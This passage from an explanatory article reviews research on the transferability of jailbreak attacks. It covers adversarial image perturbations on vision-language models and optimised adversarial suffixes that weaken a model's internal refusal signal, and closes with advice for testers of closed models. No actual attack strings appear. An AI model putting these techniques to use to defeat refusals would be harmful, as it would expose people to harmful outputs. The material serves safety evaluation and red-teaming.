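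The 2025 version has some evidence for this claim about connectors. No two of the vision-language models it compared had similar representations of images just after the connector. When the researchers left out the connector and directly optimised the numbers entering the language model, the attacks did transfer. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of attacks to transfer between independent language models, since those attacks entered at much the same point. The difference may arise because many of the vision-language models are built on the same or closely related language models.

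The classifier experiments are good evidence that the point at which an attack enters a model affects whether it transfers. The explanation for images is more tentative. The researchers tested only models that attach a vision component to an existing language model, not ones trained on images and text together from the start. The success of their attacks on the language models' internal numbers also varied greatly between random seeds.

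### Three properties that track transfer

Text attacks also differ in how well they transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025; journal version June 2026) looked for the reasons inside the models. They studied adversarial suffixes, which are short, apparently meaningless strings that an optimiser produces and an attacker adds to the end of a request. The suffixes were made for 100 harmful requests on four open-weight models, with 10,000 for each of the two smaller models and 100 for each of the others.

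The researchers measured refusal inside a model using the difference between its average representations of harmful and harmless requests. A suffix was more likely to work if the request by itself produced a weaker refusal signal, if the suffix reduced that signal more, and if the suffix also caused larger changes unrelated to refusal. The reduction in the refusal signal was generally the best predictor of success. When the researchers considered all three properties together, the strength of the request's own refusal signal had no clear effect on Llama 2.

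Similarity of meaning mattered much less. A suffix that worked on one request was only slightly more likely to work on another request about something similar.

Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes and some suffixes worked on many requests, as an additive scale assumes. But a suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for and worked on others. The properties also depend on the target's internal state, so the same suffix can weaken refusal strongly in one model and barely affect it in another. That would appear in a transfer matrix as pair-specific transfer.

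Ball and colleagues compared transfer between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes found on Llama, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than the reverse, and the same three properties helped predict which ones would work. From Qwen to Llama, successes were so rare that none of the estimated effects was statistically significant, despite 8,000 combinations of request and suffix. One of those effects was 0.63, compared with a significant 0.93 from Llama to Qwen. It is therefore unclear whether the properties matter less from Qwen to Llama or whether there were too few successes to tell.

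### Weaknesses that a search can miss

A search that needs to break only one model does not select for attacks that would also break others. Suppose 1,000 images would break X, and 10 of them would also break Y. If each search on X is equally likely to end at any of the 1,000, then 50 searches would miss all 10 shared images about 60% of the time. In those cases, the cell for X's attacks on Y would show 0 out of 50, even though the models share weaknesses.

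Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their study. There are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, compared with roughly 10^100 possibilities for a typical adversarial suffix. That gives an optimiser far more ways to break one model without affecting others. It could also explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one. The researchers don't rule out transferable image attacks, and say a different optimisation method might have changed their findings. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since produced image attacks on a single source model that transferred to other model families. They attribute earlier failures to attacks that fitted their source model too closely.

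Failed transfers are therefore poor evidence that a target is safe. Each of the 30 models in the first experiment resisted nearly all the images made for the others, but an image made for that model succeeded. Anyone who can download a model can attack it directly. For a model that outsiders can't download, the most relevant rows are those of its closest available relatives. If a company builds a commercial model by further training an open-weight one, testers should try attacks found on that open-weight model before drawing conclusions from the failure of attacks made for unrelated models.
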